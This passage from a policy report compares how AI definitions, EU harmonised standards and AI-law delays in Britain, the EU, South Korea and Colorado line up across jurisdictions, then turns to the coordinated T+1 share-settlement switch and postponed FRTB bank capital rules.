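The OECD reads its definition more broadly. It calls the definition "inclusive", says it covers systems "ranging from simple to complex", and gives simple classifiers as an example. It also warns that a simple system may still carry risk. Both credit scores would probably count as AI under this reading.

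Colorado's 2024 text supports the same reading as the OECD's. It excluded calculators, databases and spreadsheets from its high-risk category, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as whether to grant a loan. That exception makes little sense unless legislators thought a spreadsheet could be an AI system. The Commission, by contrast, does not count ordinary spreadsheet software as AI. The postcode score, calculated in a spreadsheet, would therefore fall outside the EU's law and arguably inside Colorado's, although the two definitions are nearly identical. This reading of Colorado's text is based only on its exceptions, and a court might have decided that taking an average does not "infer" anything.

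Lawyers at Linklaters, writing for Conventus Law, agree that the guidelines leave many cases unclear but doubt that this matters much in practice. They argue that the heavily regulated uses of AI usually need sophisticated technology that is obviously AI, and that the question is largely academic for other uses. The Commission also says that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. Credit scoring is an exception to the lawyers' argument, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use and a lender can do it with very simple statistics. Whether the applicant gets the Act's protection then depends on whether the lender's system meets the definition of AI.

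The OECD's post accepts that governments may need extra criteria to narrow the definition for a particular use. The shared definition gives legislatures a common vocabulary, but each still decides what its law covers. The exact boundary of the definition hardly matters for the most capable models, because nobody disputes that they are AI and legislatures use other definitions to single them out.

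### How a European standard gets legal effect

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs and ensure human oversight, among other duties, but it mostly states these duties in general terms. European harmonised standards turn them into detailed requirements. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the EU took this method from its product safety laws, not from earlier digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

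A standard goes through several stages before it has any legal effect:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the recognised European standards bodies. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standard with experts from industry, academia and civil society.
3. CEN and CENELEC's members comment on the draft, and the two bodies publish the final version.
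4. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

A company that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the company broke the law. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and companies may comply in other ways.

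People often overlook the last stage, when the Official Journal publishes the reference to a harmonised standard. Standards specialist Adam Leon Smith warns in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standard does not create a presumption of conformity without this step. A company that adopts the standard after its publication but before the reference appears has good engineering guidance but no legal advantage.

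The Commission's request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and accuracy. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), notes that the request leaves out the separate duties of general-purpose model developers. Those developers can rely on the EU Code of Practice, but the Commission says that only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity. The EU's most powerful tool for aligning technical requirements is therefore not yet available for frontier models.

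### Why the EU did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, allows a European standard to refer to an international one or adopt it in full, so European bodies do not have to write everything themselves. The Commission says European standardisation preferably relies on international work.

The AI Act's record on common technical standards is mixed. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* contrasts a "home-grown" European standard on quality management with ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging that was going through the European process at the same time. A method for recording what an AI system did can serve many legal systems, but quality management caused more difficulty.

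Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system that includes a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing and data management, and a way of monitoring products after sale. In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which tells an organisation how to set up and maintain an AI management system, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. An outside auditor can certify the result. However, the European Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions did not fit Article 17, and asked for a new one.

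According to the JRC's brief, the underlying problem is that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The standards also focus on how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates a particular product from its conception until after its sale.

A recruitment tool that wrongly rejects older applicants shows the difference. An employer managing risks to its own objectives might count the lost talent, lawsuits and bad publicity, and decide that fixing the tool would cost more. Under the AI Act, the provider has to start with the harm to the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess the effects of their systems on individuals and society, but it leaves them considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

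Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore have different legal effects under two laws with matching definitions of AI. Colorado's 2024 text let a company use compliance with the standard as part of a legal defence if it had also found and corrected its violation. In the EU, the certificate creates no presumption that the company meets Article 17.

### The European standards in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC completed the replacement, EN 18286, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission published the reference.

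That was almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. Under the Act's original timetable, many of the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, so even the first standard would have been ten weeks late. Other standards were further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard on arguably the Act's central duty, went out to members for comment only in May 2026.

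The JRC reported in 2024 that work on standards was slower than expected because committee members struggled to agree on what new standards should cover. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation attributes a heavier burden on companies than expected to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

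The delay weakens the case for writing separate European standards, but it does not show that adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been better. A standard with the wrong aim could have given companies a presumption of conformity without protecting the people the Act is meant to protect. The Commission arguably erred in making the duties depend so heavily on standards that did not yet exist.

### Crosswalks and the EU–US list of terms

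Governments that cannot agree on a standard can still publish a crosswalk, a table that maps the requirements of one framework onto those of another. NIST, the US standards agency, has produced crosswalks linking its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business.

The US–Japan mapping cannot match transparency one-to-one in either direction, because the two frameworks divide the concept differently. NIST's framework treats "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI, which corresponds to two separate principles in Japan's guidelines, transparency and accountability. Japan's transparency principle also includes explaining a system's outputs, which NIST puts under another heading, "explainable and interpretable".

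Such a row helps a company that has already documented its system for one country see which documents are relevant in the other and where it has more to do. But a crosswalk does not show whether the company has done enough, and neither government has to accept documents prepared for the other. European harmonised standards contain a similar table, an annex that links each legal requirement to a clause of the standard. This table carries more weight because the standard itself can have legal effect.

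The EU and the United States tried to agree on terms as well. Their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials and ministers, published a joint list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and a second edition at its April 2024 meeting. Neither edition was binding. The council did not meet again before Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. That month, as Faveri and colleagues recount, the new administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and turned to sustaining American dominance in the field.

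The list depended on two governments continuing to maintain it. The OECD definition is less fragile because legislators have written it into statutes, where it stays until they repeal it.

### Who should write the standards

The economic argument for international standards is strong. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and describe companies that do not know which standards and frameworks to follow. If several governments accepted one standard, a company could build one compliance system and hire one auditor. ISO has members in more than 160 countries, including many with too few specialists to write their own AI standards. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base technical regulations for goods on international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

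Critics object that private committees, in which companies supply much of the expertise, should not decide questions about people's rights. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory took a version of this objection to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*, 2025). It complained that CEN and CENELEC need not publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests (summarised in CADE, *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*).

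Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but two days later the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness. In a letter in April, Anjinho (2026) had asked whether the Commission had any legal means of demanding it, citing a Court of Justice judgment of March 2024. The Court had held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing those at issue. Secrecy about who writes such standards is therefore hard to defend.

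In the Commission's defence, it does not automatically accept what a committee produces, and its officials attend the meetings as observers. It also funds wider participation through StandICT, which has distributed more than €7 million among over 900 European standards experts. That is roughly €8,000 each, a modest sum beside what a large technology company can spend on a full-time representative. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports new Commission proposals to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more say. These could widen participation among companies, but faster committees may leave civil society volunteers less time to take part.

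The objection also assumes that standards committees will settle the difficult questions, but often they will not. The JRC's brief accepts that a general standard may be unable to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. Such a standard can instead require providers to choose suitable measures and justify them. A company selling a recruitment tool would then decide how many wrong rejections are tolerable, subject to checks by an assessor or regulator. A more representative committee would not change this unless the committee or the legislature was willing to set a limit.

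International standards are therefore safest for methods such as logging, where countries can use the same technique for different legal purposes. Legislators should set the limits on harm themselves, or at least say whose interests a standard must protect, as the AI Act does. This would keep much of the saving from common standards, but politicians would have to make decisions they have so far found easier to delegate.

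## AI laws delayed while governments watched each other

Several governments besides the EU put off AI rules between early 2025 and the summer of 2026. Britain shelved a promised law on frontier models, South Korea brought its AI law into force but deferred the fines, and Colorado twice postponed the start of its AI Act. An obvious explanation is that each government was watching its rivals and did not want to be the first to burden its own companies. If so, the delays are a form of regulatory synchronisation that postpones protection.

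But governments also postpone rules because companies lobby against them or because the guidance is unfinished. A delay therefore counts as synchronisation only if it passes the same test as a copied law, which requires a stated reason, a textual link or a date moved in response to another jurisdiction.

### Britain's frontier AI bill

In November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed to let governments test their frontier models before release. The UK's Labour government, elected in July 2024, promised a bill with binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The bill would have made the voluntary testing agreement compulsory (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within the next year. In January 2025 the government agreed with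 MPs that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly publish a consultation (SCL, 2025, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*).

The following month, unnamed Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would delay the bill until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* added that fear of an American backlash had already delayed the bill repeatedly. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) is more cautious, stating only that Britain "may be seeking to align itself". It relies on The Guardian's article, so it does not independently confirm the story.

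In public, ministers gave other reasons. On 10 February 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that frontier models were the one area existing regulators did not cover. He promised legislation "in due course", after a consultation, because the field was complicated and moving fast (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Kyle's department told The Guardian that it was refining its proposals to encourage innovation and investment. In April, Vallance said the bill would focus on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this as a sign that ministers were saving the bill for more advanced systems than people had expected. When the MP Sarah Olney asked in June why the consultation was late, the minister did not hear the question over the noise in the chamber and offered to write to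 her (Westminster Brief, *Topical Questions*).

Some circumstantial evidence supports the unnamed sources. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, had asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to US Vice President JD Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation. In February 2025 Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. This is consistent with the government moving closer to Washington on AI, but it does not explain the bill's timing.

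The United States had no federal law on frontier models, so Britain could only have been matching the absence of one. That would still count as synchronisation if ministers chose to have no law for as long as the United States had none. But with no legal texts to compare, the case depends on the ministers' motive, and the only direct evidence of that comes from anonymous sources. I consider the 2025 delay a plausible but unproven case of synchronisation.

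### The British position in late 2026

By the end of 2025 ministers had stopped promising a bill. In November the government told the Lords that it could not confirm the timing of one (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). On 3 December, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told Onwurah's committee that she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill", which Onwurah said sounded like a no (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025)).

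A year later, ministers were openly giving international reasons for waiting. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's four aims: people should be able to control AI systems, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. Britain is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards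 sooner, but his government has no timetable for a law.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further in a BBC interview on 6 December, arguing that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Officials similarly fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is set up.

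Burnham's position is closer to synchronisation than Reynolds's, because he intends British law to follow a common text, though no such text exists yet. Reynolds was worried about how companies would react, which is the reasoning behind a level-playing-field clause. In a statute, such a clause would at least specify the condition for going ahead and who decides whether it has been met. Britain's condition appears only in ministers' remarks, and nobody is responsible for deciding when to stop waiting.

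Reynolds's prediction is hard to test. California, New York and Illinois have imposed duties on the same developers, which suggests that a single jurisdiction can act, but none of those laws requires developers to submit a model to the government before release. OpenAI and Anthropic are also based in California and would find the state harder to abandon than a foreign market. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

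The government's conduct partly supports Byrne. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers evidently thought they could take this power without an international agreement, though they might never use it. Burnham has conceded that the bill does not fully deal with the wider risks of AI.

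### Why the EU moved its high-risk dates

The European Commission proposed its delay on 19 November 2025 in a package of changes to digital law described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original AI Act set its rules to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, and on 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

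The Commission wanted to replace these dates with a trigger. Once it decided that enough standards and other guidance were available for companies to comply, the duties would start six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for systems in products. If it made no such decision in time, the duties would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. For example, a decision on 1 March 2027 would have made the duties for a recruitment tool apply from 1 September 2027.

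Under the trigger, companies could not know the starting date until the Commission had acted, and might then have had only six months to prepare. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, wanted dates that companies could plan around. In the agreement of 7 May 2026 they dropped the trigger and made the Commission's two fallback dates fixed. This gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed, and the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

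The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the first of the old deadlines. As well as relaxing the law, the amendment added new prohibited practices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

The official reasons for the delay were mostly about Europe. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) summarises them as simplifying the law, reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with problems in implementation, and the regulation attributes the delay to late standards and national authorities that were not ready. None of these reasons depends on a foreign rule. The Commission's first design is further evidence that the Commission was not waiting for competing governments,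 because it tied the starting date to the readiness of European guidance rather than to what those governments did.

The United States did put pressure on the EU. Jackson quotes Vance attacking Europe's "excessive regulation" in Paris and Trump describing EU fines on technology companies as "a form of taxation". Competitiveness was also a general aim of the Commission's simplification programme. These pressures may have made officials more willing to postpone the duties and less inclined to look for a quicker solution. But a government can lighten a rule to help its companies compete without trying to match a particular foreign rule, and the standards would have been late regardless of the US government's views.

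### South Korea's law without fines

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act covers generative AI, "high-impact" systems (roughly what the EU calls high-risk) and the most powerful models. In February 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* quoted a call for a grace period of two to three years on parts of the law, on the grounds that Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into practice and the whole industry might suffer. The argument's only comparison with other countries is that they had not yet acted.

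South Korea's science ministry rejected a suspension of AI regulatory provisions in September 2025 but offered a grace period on fines, according to Yoo's *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (2025). The grace period may differ little from a suspension. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". According to the US government's International Trade Administration, the ministry will generally put off investigations as well as fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The fines are also small, at most 30 million won (about $20,800).

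Korea is unlikely to have been following the EU, because its ministry announced the grace period ten weeks before the Commission proposed a delay. European companies were already asking for one, so Korean officials may well have known that an EU delay was possible. But Korea still brought its law into force on schedule, two months after the Commission's proposal.

The reasons officials gave were also domestic. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that the September draft of the Act's enforcement decree suggested a possible grace period to limit confusion and the burden on companies. In Asia News Network's *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*, officials say they want to help the industry prepare, and do not cite a European postponement. Lim Mun-yeong, the vice chairman of the president's council on AI strategy, argued that "we can't delay indefinitely"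 because further delay would damage Korea's position in the global AI race.

Korean campaigners cited the EU's law as a reason to make Korea's stricter rather than to delay it. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, pointed out that the EU bans some uses of AI while the Korean Act bans none (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*).

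### Colorado's changing start date

Governor Jared Polis had doubts about Colorado's AI Act when he signed it in May 2024, and he asked legislators to revisit it before its effective date of February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). The Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which meant running risk-management programmes and assessing the effects of their systems. It also gave people the right to appeal against certain automated decisions.

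Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session in August, citing high costs for businesses and for state and local government, but they could not reach a compromise there either (Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025)). They settled for moving the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to consider amendments in the next session (Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*).

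On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments in favour of disclosure, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. People keep some rights after an adverse decision, including the right to correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, to get a human review. However, EPIC's *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* notes that many of the industries likely to automate such decisions are exempt.

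The federal government influenced Colorado more than any other state did. EPIC describes the old Act as a prime target of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI landscape* mentions a federal legal challenge as well as criticism from industry. Polis himself had supported a Republican proposal to stop states regulating AI for ten years. But the federal government was threatening to override Colorado's law, not offering a rule to copy, and legislators had begun trying to amend the Act before Trump returned to office.

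Colorado's law now starts on 1 January, the same date as New York's and Illinois's, but this is weak evidence of coordination, because 1 January is a natural start date for any law. Although New York and Illinois copied much from California, Colorado's law concerns automated decisions about individuals, not catastrophic risks from frontier models.

### Which delays were synchronisation

The evidence for matching is weaker than four delays in eighteen months might suggest.

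| | What changed | Main official reason | Evidence of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Frontier AI bill never introduced | In 2025, more work on the proposals; in 2026, international agreement first | Unnamed sources in 2025; ministers' public statements in 2026, but no foreign rule to match |
| EU | High-risk duties moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | Late standards and unprepared authorities | None in the main official reasons |
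| South Korea | Fines deferred for at least a year | Companies need time to prepare | None; announced before the EU's proposal |
| Colorado | Start moved from February to June 2026, then to January 2027 | Costs, and time to agree on amendments | None; federal pressure on the state |

Three of the four delays would probably have happened even if the other governments had kept to their timetables. The EU would still have had no finished standards, and Colorado's legislators would still have disagreed. South Korea's ministry would probably still have offered its grace period, since it was responding to its own companies. The causes were similar in all three places. Industry complained about cost, and duties arrived before the guidance on how to meet them. Only Britain might have acted differently if another government had.

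The distinction affects what would end the delay. The EU can finish its standards, and Korea's ministry can publish guidance and start imposing fines. If Britain is waiting for Washington or the G20, British officials can do much less to end the wait.

### What a government loses by waiting

The clearest harm to Britain from the delay is that the government still cannot require some safeguards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps, including no statutory power to get access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. The 2025 bill was meant to provide at least the power to get access. Three years after the nine companies agreed to testing, Britain still relies on them to cooperate voluntarily.

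Delay matters more as the risks grow. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister quotes a warning from the AI Security Institute that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". In the same session, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Ministers can ask a company for such evidence, but they have no general power to demand it. A law could have given officials more information and some practice in using it, even if it might not have prevented any particular incident.

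Waiting for Washington has been especially unproductive because Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. American states did act, and since September 2025 Britain could have copied California's requirements that developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. These requirements do not include the compulsory testing that Reynolds fears would drive companies away. A developer that already reports incidents to California seems unlikely to withdraw from Britain because it has to send a similar report there.

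Delay can also change what a law contains. Colorado's legislators gave themselves five more months to consider amendments, then removed the Act's central duties in the next session. In Britain, a bill to make existing tests compulsory became one about superintelligence and was then dropped.

South Korea's approach probably loses less, despite the weak enforcement. Companies already have legal duties, and the ministry can start fining them without new legislation. The EU's approach is worse for people assessed by high-risk systems before December 2027, but the duties will start then unless legislators vote for another delay. Britain has neither duties in force nor a date for introducing them. If the G20 fails to agree in November 2027, no British rule will take effect by default, and ministers can give the same reason for waiting again.

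## Two financial deadlines: share settlement and bank capital

Financial regulators have been more open than AI ministers about waiting for one another. In January 2025 Britain's bank regulator put off its new capital rules by a year and named the United States as the reason. In the same month a British taskforce recommended that share trades settle faster from 11 October 2027, a date the EU's markets regulator had already proposed. In both cases officials wanted to match other jurisdictions' timing. The settlement date has not changed so far, but the EU and Britain have both delayed their capital rules by two years.

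### What mismatched settlement costs a fund

Settlement is the step at which the buyer of a share pays and the seller hands it over. In Europe it usually happens two business days after the deal, a cycle known as T+2. The United States, Canada and Mexico moved to one business day, or T+1, in May 2024. A shorter cycle leaves less time for a bank or broker to default between agreeing a trade and completing it, which is the main reason Bloomberg's *UK Set to Make T+1 Switch in 2027 in Tandem With Europe* gives for the change.

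If markets settle at different speeds, investors who deal in several of them may also have to pay for a purchase before they receive the money from a sale. Suppose a fund sells $10 million of French shares on a Monday and buys $10 million of US shares the same day. It owes the money in New York on Tuesday, but the buyer of its French shares doesn't pay until Wednesday, so the fund has to borrow $10 million overnight. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, that costs about $1,370 ($10 million × 0.05 ÷ 365). If the fund makes the same switch on a Thursday, the loan runs from Friday to Monday and costs about $4,110.

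These sums are small next to the trade, but a fund that made the Monday switch every week would spend about $71,000 a year on interest. To avoid borrowing, it could sell the French shares a day earlier and go uninvested for a day, or keep spare cash, which usually earns less than shares. A fund moving from American shares to French ones doesn't need a loan, but its money sits idle overnight.

The same gap would open inside Europe if the EU moved to T+1 and Britain stayed at T+2. A fund switching from British shares to French ones would need the overnight loan. Industry groups warned that such a split would raise trading costs and asked for a coordinated move.

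### How Europe arrived at 11 October 2027

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, proposed the date. According to PostTrade 360, the Swiss Securities Post-Trade Council recommended October 2027, assuming the EU and Britain would move together. Britain's Accelerated Settlement Taskforce then confirmed 11 October. Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, set up the taskforce in December 2022, and its members include banks such as Citi and Goldman Sachs.

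None of these bodies could change the law, and no joint legal act covers all three jurisdictions. The EU makes the change by amending its regulation on central securities depositories, the institutions that record who owns securities and carry out settlement. Britain kept its own version of that regulation after leaving the EU, and the taskforce asked the Treasury to amend it, as Global Trading's *UK confirms EU T+1 transition alignment* explains. Switzerland is outside both regimes and has to make the change under its own rules. Any of the three could still postpone without breaking a commitment to the others.

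Andrew Douglas, who chairs the British taskforce's technical group, told Global Trading that the UK and the EU "independently reached the same conclusion on date". However, ESMA had already published its proposal, and Douglas's group knew that the industry wanted a single date, so the match seems to be regulatory synchronisation rather than coincidence. Douglas may have meant only that the taskforce had checked the date against British needs and found nothing better. If so, the date is more likely to last, since a government is less likely to abandon a date that suits it anyway. The Swiss recommendation was clearly synchronised, because the council made it conditional on what the EU and Britain would do.

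The Swiss council also planned for a delay on one side. It advised the Swiss and Liechtenstein markets to align with whichever jurisdiction moved first, as long as that was no earlier than October 2027. For example, if Britain had trouble with its systems and postponed to 2028, Switzerland would go ahead with the EU.

The three jurisdictions have since made delay harder. On 25 March 2026 the British taskforce, its EU counterpart and a Swiss task force published a joint testing plan, which Crowdfund Insider's *EU, UK, Switzerland Roll Out Unified Testing Framework* describes as the first to span all three. It sets five periods between 1 February and 10 September 2027 in which banks, brokers and settlement systems can rehearse the change together. More than 50 firms had asked for one plan instead of separate national ones. The rehearsals matter partly because trades from Friday 8 October, under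 the old cycle, and from Monday 11 October, under the new one, will both fall due on Tuesday 12 October.

The Europeans will move together, but by then North America will have been ahead for more than three years. The United States moved without waiting for Europe, which created the gap in the example above. Douglas sees a "second-mover advantage" in the delay, because European firms can learn from American mistakes. In a Citigroup poll published in September 2024, a third of the projects connected with the North American switch, mostly automation and hiring, were still unfinished.

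### What the trading-book rules require

Bank capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks had too little capital to cover their trading losses. The Basel Committee responded with the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which it adopted in 2016 and finished revising in January 2019. The FRTB is part of Basel III, the wider set of capital standards that followed the crisis.

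A bank's trading book consists of the shares, bonds and derivatives it holds for trading. Under the FRTB, the bank must hold capital against the chance that these will fall in value, and it can calculate the amount in two ways. One is the standardised approach, which uses the regulator's formula. The main part of the formula depends on how sensitive the holdings are to changes in prices and interest rates, and the formula adds charges for the risk that an issuer defaults and for unusual instruments.

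Alternatively, the bank can use its own model with its supervisor's permission. The FRTB makes that permission harder to get and to keep. Each trading desk must regularly show that its risk model produces changes in value close to those from the models the bank uses to price its positions. A desk that fails must go back to using the formula. The bank must also find enough real market prices for each risk in its model, and hold extra capital for those where it can't. A separate Basel III rule, the output floor, limits how much any bank can reduce its total capital by using its own models.

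### Waiting for the United States

Members of the Basel Committee first agreed to apply the trading-book standards from 1 January 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. The table shows what happened next in the three jurisdictions that matter most to large European banks.

| | Original plan | Changes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026, then 1 January 2027 | Rules start on 1 January 2027, with relief until 31 December 2029 |
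| UK | 1 January 2025 | 1 July 2025, then 1 January 2026, then 1 January 2027 | Rules start on 1 January 2027, but those on banks' own trading models start a year later |
| US | Proposal of 2023 | New proposal in March 2026 | No final rules |

The EU first postponed its rules in July 2024. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that Canada and Japan had already applied the standards, but the United States had not, and had not made clear when or how it would. A second postponement followed in June 2025, which the European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (2025) attributes to further delays in "some major global jurisdictions". The second postponement became law in September 2025, when the EU published it in its Official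 Journal, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date of own funds requirements for market risk* (2025).

Britain linked its delays to other countries' timetables more directly. In September 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, announced a second six-month delay, partly because it was watching those timetables. In January 2025 it added another year to allow "greater clarity to emerge about plans for its implementation in the United States", and also cited British competitiveness and growth. This clearly meets the test for deliberate matching, because the PRA moved a date and gave another country's timetable as a reason.

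The British delay was broader than the EU's because the PRA postponed its whole final Basel package, including the rules on ordinary lending, whereas the EU has applied everything except the trading-book part since January 2025. But the PRA also shortened the phase-in periods, so the date of full implementation stayed at 1 January 2030. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) confirmed the start date and delayed the new rules on trading models until 1 January 2028.

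At the start of December 2026, the American rules that both were waiting for were still not final. In March the Federal Reserve and two other agencies had withdrawn their 2023 proposal and issued new ones (R Street Institute (2026), in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*). The new version had no start date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, pointed out that banks' risk teams would struggle to get money for the work without one. It was also less strict. The trade body ISDA calculated that US regulators had cut the capital effect of the FRTB's internal-model rules by 59 per cent (Bautzer (2026), in *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). The regulators also rejected the output floor (Wilkes (2026), in *Europe’s next chore*).

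Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the central bank to vote on final rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). Europe may therefore learn the final American rules only weeks before its own take effect.

### Article 461a as a level-playing-field clause

The EU's postponements rested on a specific power, Article 461a of its Capital Requirements Regulation. The article requires the Commission to monitor how other jurisdictions apply the trading-book standards. If it finds significant deviations, it may do two things to keep competition fair:

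- postpone the start of the EU's rules by up to two years;
- make temporary, targeted changes to the capital requirements for up to three years.

The Commission uses a delegated act, a type of law it can adopt alone within limits set by the European Parliament and the Council. Either body can then block the act within three months, extendable by another three.

Article 461a specifies what has to happen abroad, who decides whether it has happened, and how long the EU may wait. By contrast, Britain's wait for an international agreement on AI has no time limit. Under Article 461a, the rules apply by default as legislators wrote them if the Commission does nothing, or if Parliament or the Council blocks its act.

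The clause still leaves the Commission a lot of discretion, especially over which countries to compare the EU with. Canada and Japan had gone ahead, but the Commission gave more weight to places with many internationally active banks, above all the United States. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect European banks from their main competitors. It also means that a country with a large banking industry can delay the EU's rules by delaying its own, without negotiating.

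By the end of 2025 the Commission had used up both years of postponement. It then turned to its other power.

### The relief adopted in June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Commission adopted a third delegated act. The trading-book rules start on 1 January 2027, with temporary relief from that day until 31 December 2029. The relief is not a postponement, which the Commission no longer had the power to grant.

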